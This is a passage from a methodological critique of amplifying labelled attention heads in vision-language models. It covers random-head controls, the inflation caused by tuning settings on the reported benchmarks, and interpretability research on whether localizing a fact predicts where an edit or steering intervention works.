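A good control would use layer-matched random heads, as Kadir and Sonntag did, and amplify many such sets by the same gains. Because the labels can change from token to token, the number of random heads would have to match the number of labelled heads at each token. Turning the labelled heads down slightly would be a useful second check, since it should lower accuracy if they normally help.

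Amplification could also raise accuracy by reducing sampling errors, without improving perception or reasoning. Suppose a model samples words according to their probabilities, and the right word leads its only alternative by 1.0 logit, which gives it a probability of 0.73. If the amplified heads raise the lead to 1.3, the probability becomes 0.79. Over hundreds of words of reasoning, the model would then make fewer sampling errors. Lowering the sampling temperature, which makes likely words more likely, would have the same effect. Comparing the method with the original model at its best temperature would control for this.

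Accuracy fell when a looser threshold let more heads count as reasoning heads, which Lu and colleagues attribute to dilution by less functional heads. But amplifying three times as many heads by a factor of 1.3 also disturbs the model much more, which could also lower accuracy. One could separate these explanations by amplifying only newly added heads, using as many as were in the original group. If accuracy rose as much as it did with the original group, the stricter threshold would have selected fewer heads but not better ones.

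### Settings chosen on the reported benchmarks

Lu and colleagues chose their settings on Ocean-R1 using sweeps that covered at least five of the six benchmarks in their results table, and the paper describes no questions set aside for tuning. This inflates the results to some degree, because the best-scoring of many settings usually owes part of its score to luck.

As a rough estimate, if 150 settings were equally good and each measured accuracy had an independent random error with a standard deviation of one point, the best setting would appear about 2.6 points better than average. The real inflation is probably smaller, because neighbouring settings amplify many of the same heads and because Lu and colleagues looked for settings that worked on several benchmarks. Tuning is therefore unlikely to explain the whole average gain of 4.2 points, but it could explain a noticeable part.

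The differences between models loosely fit this picture. Across the five benchmarks, accuracy rose by an average of 5.4 points in Ocean-R1, the model used for the sweeps, but by only 2.2 points in R1-Onevision, which uses the same layer boundaries and the same gain for reasoning heads. It rose by 4.8 points in Kimi-VL, which uses its own settings. R1-Onevision may have had less to gain from the method, and only a test on fresh questions would show how much of the gap is due to tuning.

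### Where a fact is stored and where an edit works

Research on text-only models gives a more general reason not to infer a component's function from a successful intervention. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) studied 652 facts that the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J could complete, such as the country a university is in. They used causal tracing to find where the model stored each fact. They added noise to the name in the prompt so that the model no longer produced the right answer, then restored the original outputs of a few MLP layers at a time and measured how much of that answer's probability came back.

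They then used an editing method called ROME to change the weights of one MLP layer so that the model would give a false answer. If facts are easiest to change where they are stored, edits should work best in the layers where restoring the outputs had the most effect. At layer 6, the usual place for such edits, the correlation between this effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and in most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

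One reason for the weak relationship is that ROME worked almost everywhere. Its average score was above 96% in every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. This makes the result more relevant to the labels, because when an edit succeeds in nearly every layer, its success in a particular layer is weak evidence of what that layer does. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers *could* store a fact and that some happen to.

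They also tried problems closer to amplification, including one in which they edited the model to make an answer it already favoured even more likely. Across all their variants and editing methods, tracing explained at most an extra 3.2% of the variation. In their view, tracing can still show where information is carried, even though it doesn't show where a change would work best. Their experiments used short factual prompts and edited the weights of MLP layers, so they are only indirect evidence about multiplying the outputs of attention heads.

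Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, came closer because they intervened on heads. They started from an existing method that makes the language model Alpaca-7B more truthful. It uses probes to find the 16 of the model's 1,024 heads whose outputs best distinguish true answers from false ones, then adds a "truthful" direction to those outputs. At first the selected heads looked special because they clearly outperformed 16 random sets of the same size.

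Wang and Veitch then trained the best possible edit for each set of heads, instead of using the standard one. With these edits, random heads often did as well as the selected ones, and both did about as well as training the output projections in every layer. They also tried 24 random heads one at a time. Five worked just as well, though none of the five had been good at distinguishing true answers from false ones. The selected heads kept only a small advantage on multiple-choice questions. So even a comparison with random heads can mislead if the edit happens to suit the selected ones.

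This result doesn't transfer directly to amplification, because a trained edit can make a head write something new, while amplification only strengthens what the head already writes. The effect of amplification is therefore tied more closely to the head's normal output. But it still doesn't show whether that output helped because it carried a colour from the image, copied a useful word, or made the model more confident.

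### Later replies to Hase and colleagues

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) partly agreed with the criticism and partly answered it. They edited facts in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, for example by making a model associate basketball players with golf. They used causal tracing or attribution patching to choose parts of the model by their effect on the final answer, but editing only those parts often worked no better than editing the whole model. A contribution map is a form of attribution patching, so this result is evidence against using one to decide what to edit.

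The researchers did better when they first worked out the steps the models use to recall a fact. Some MLP layers look up an athlete's sport, and later components extract it and turn it into an answer. When the researchers switched to multiple-choice questions, edits to the lookup layers held up better. The models were also slower to relearn the old facts. Localisation can therefore help if it identifies a step in the computation and not only an effect on the output.

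The same approach would suit perception heads. If they supply visual details such as the colour of a bus, amplifying the heads should make those details easier for a probe to read from the residual stream in later layers. Accuracy alone can't show this effect, which should appear even on questions where the final answer doesn't change.

Failed interventions are also ambiguous. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar, 2026) examines calculations in which five language models wrote a single wrong plus or minus sign. In all five, late layers mostly decided the sign. Subtracting a "sign direction" from the residual stream to flip it corrected between 4% and 93% of new errors, depending on the case. In one test on Llama-3.3-70B it corrected 13 of 14 errors, but it corrected almost none in Phi-4, where about 15 layers contributed to the sign and the wrong sign led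 by a wide margin. By the same reasoning, R1-Onevision's tiny gain on MathVista does not show that its labels are wrong.

### Amplification as a practical fix

Lu and colleagues make a stronger case for the method as a practical tool. It needs no retraining or changes to the model's architecture, adds little computing time, and raised accuracy on every benchmark they tried. These benefits don't depend on whether a "reasoning head" actually performs reasoning, so a developer who only wants fewer mistakes can use the labels to choose which heads to amplify.

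The developer does need evidence from questions that weren't used to choose the settings, preferably questions like those the model will be given in use. The labels would be more useful in practice if they removed the need for tuning, but each of the three models has its own combination of thresholds and gains, so a new model would probably need its own search for settings.

There may also be better ways to choose an intervention. *Predictive Memory Localization* (2026) compares ways to predict the effect of steering a language model at a given layer. Knowing where the information was located added little to the predictions. A weak trial intervention was much more informative, and predictions that used it reached an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.83 on new cases. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) similarly found that directions chosen by probes often have little effect on the output. Restricting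 the probes to directions that the rest of the model responds to improved typical steering performance by 17% to 118%, depending on the model, and reduced accuracy at detecting the concept by only 3%.

For attention heads, the signed sensitivity $S$ is the limit of such a trial as the change in gain shrinks to zero. A developer could average $S$ for the correct answers over a set of practice questions and amplify the heads with the most negative averages. Comparing this method with Lu and colleagues' rule on new questions would show whether attention ratios choose heads well. It would also be the first direct use of contribution scores in amplification.
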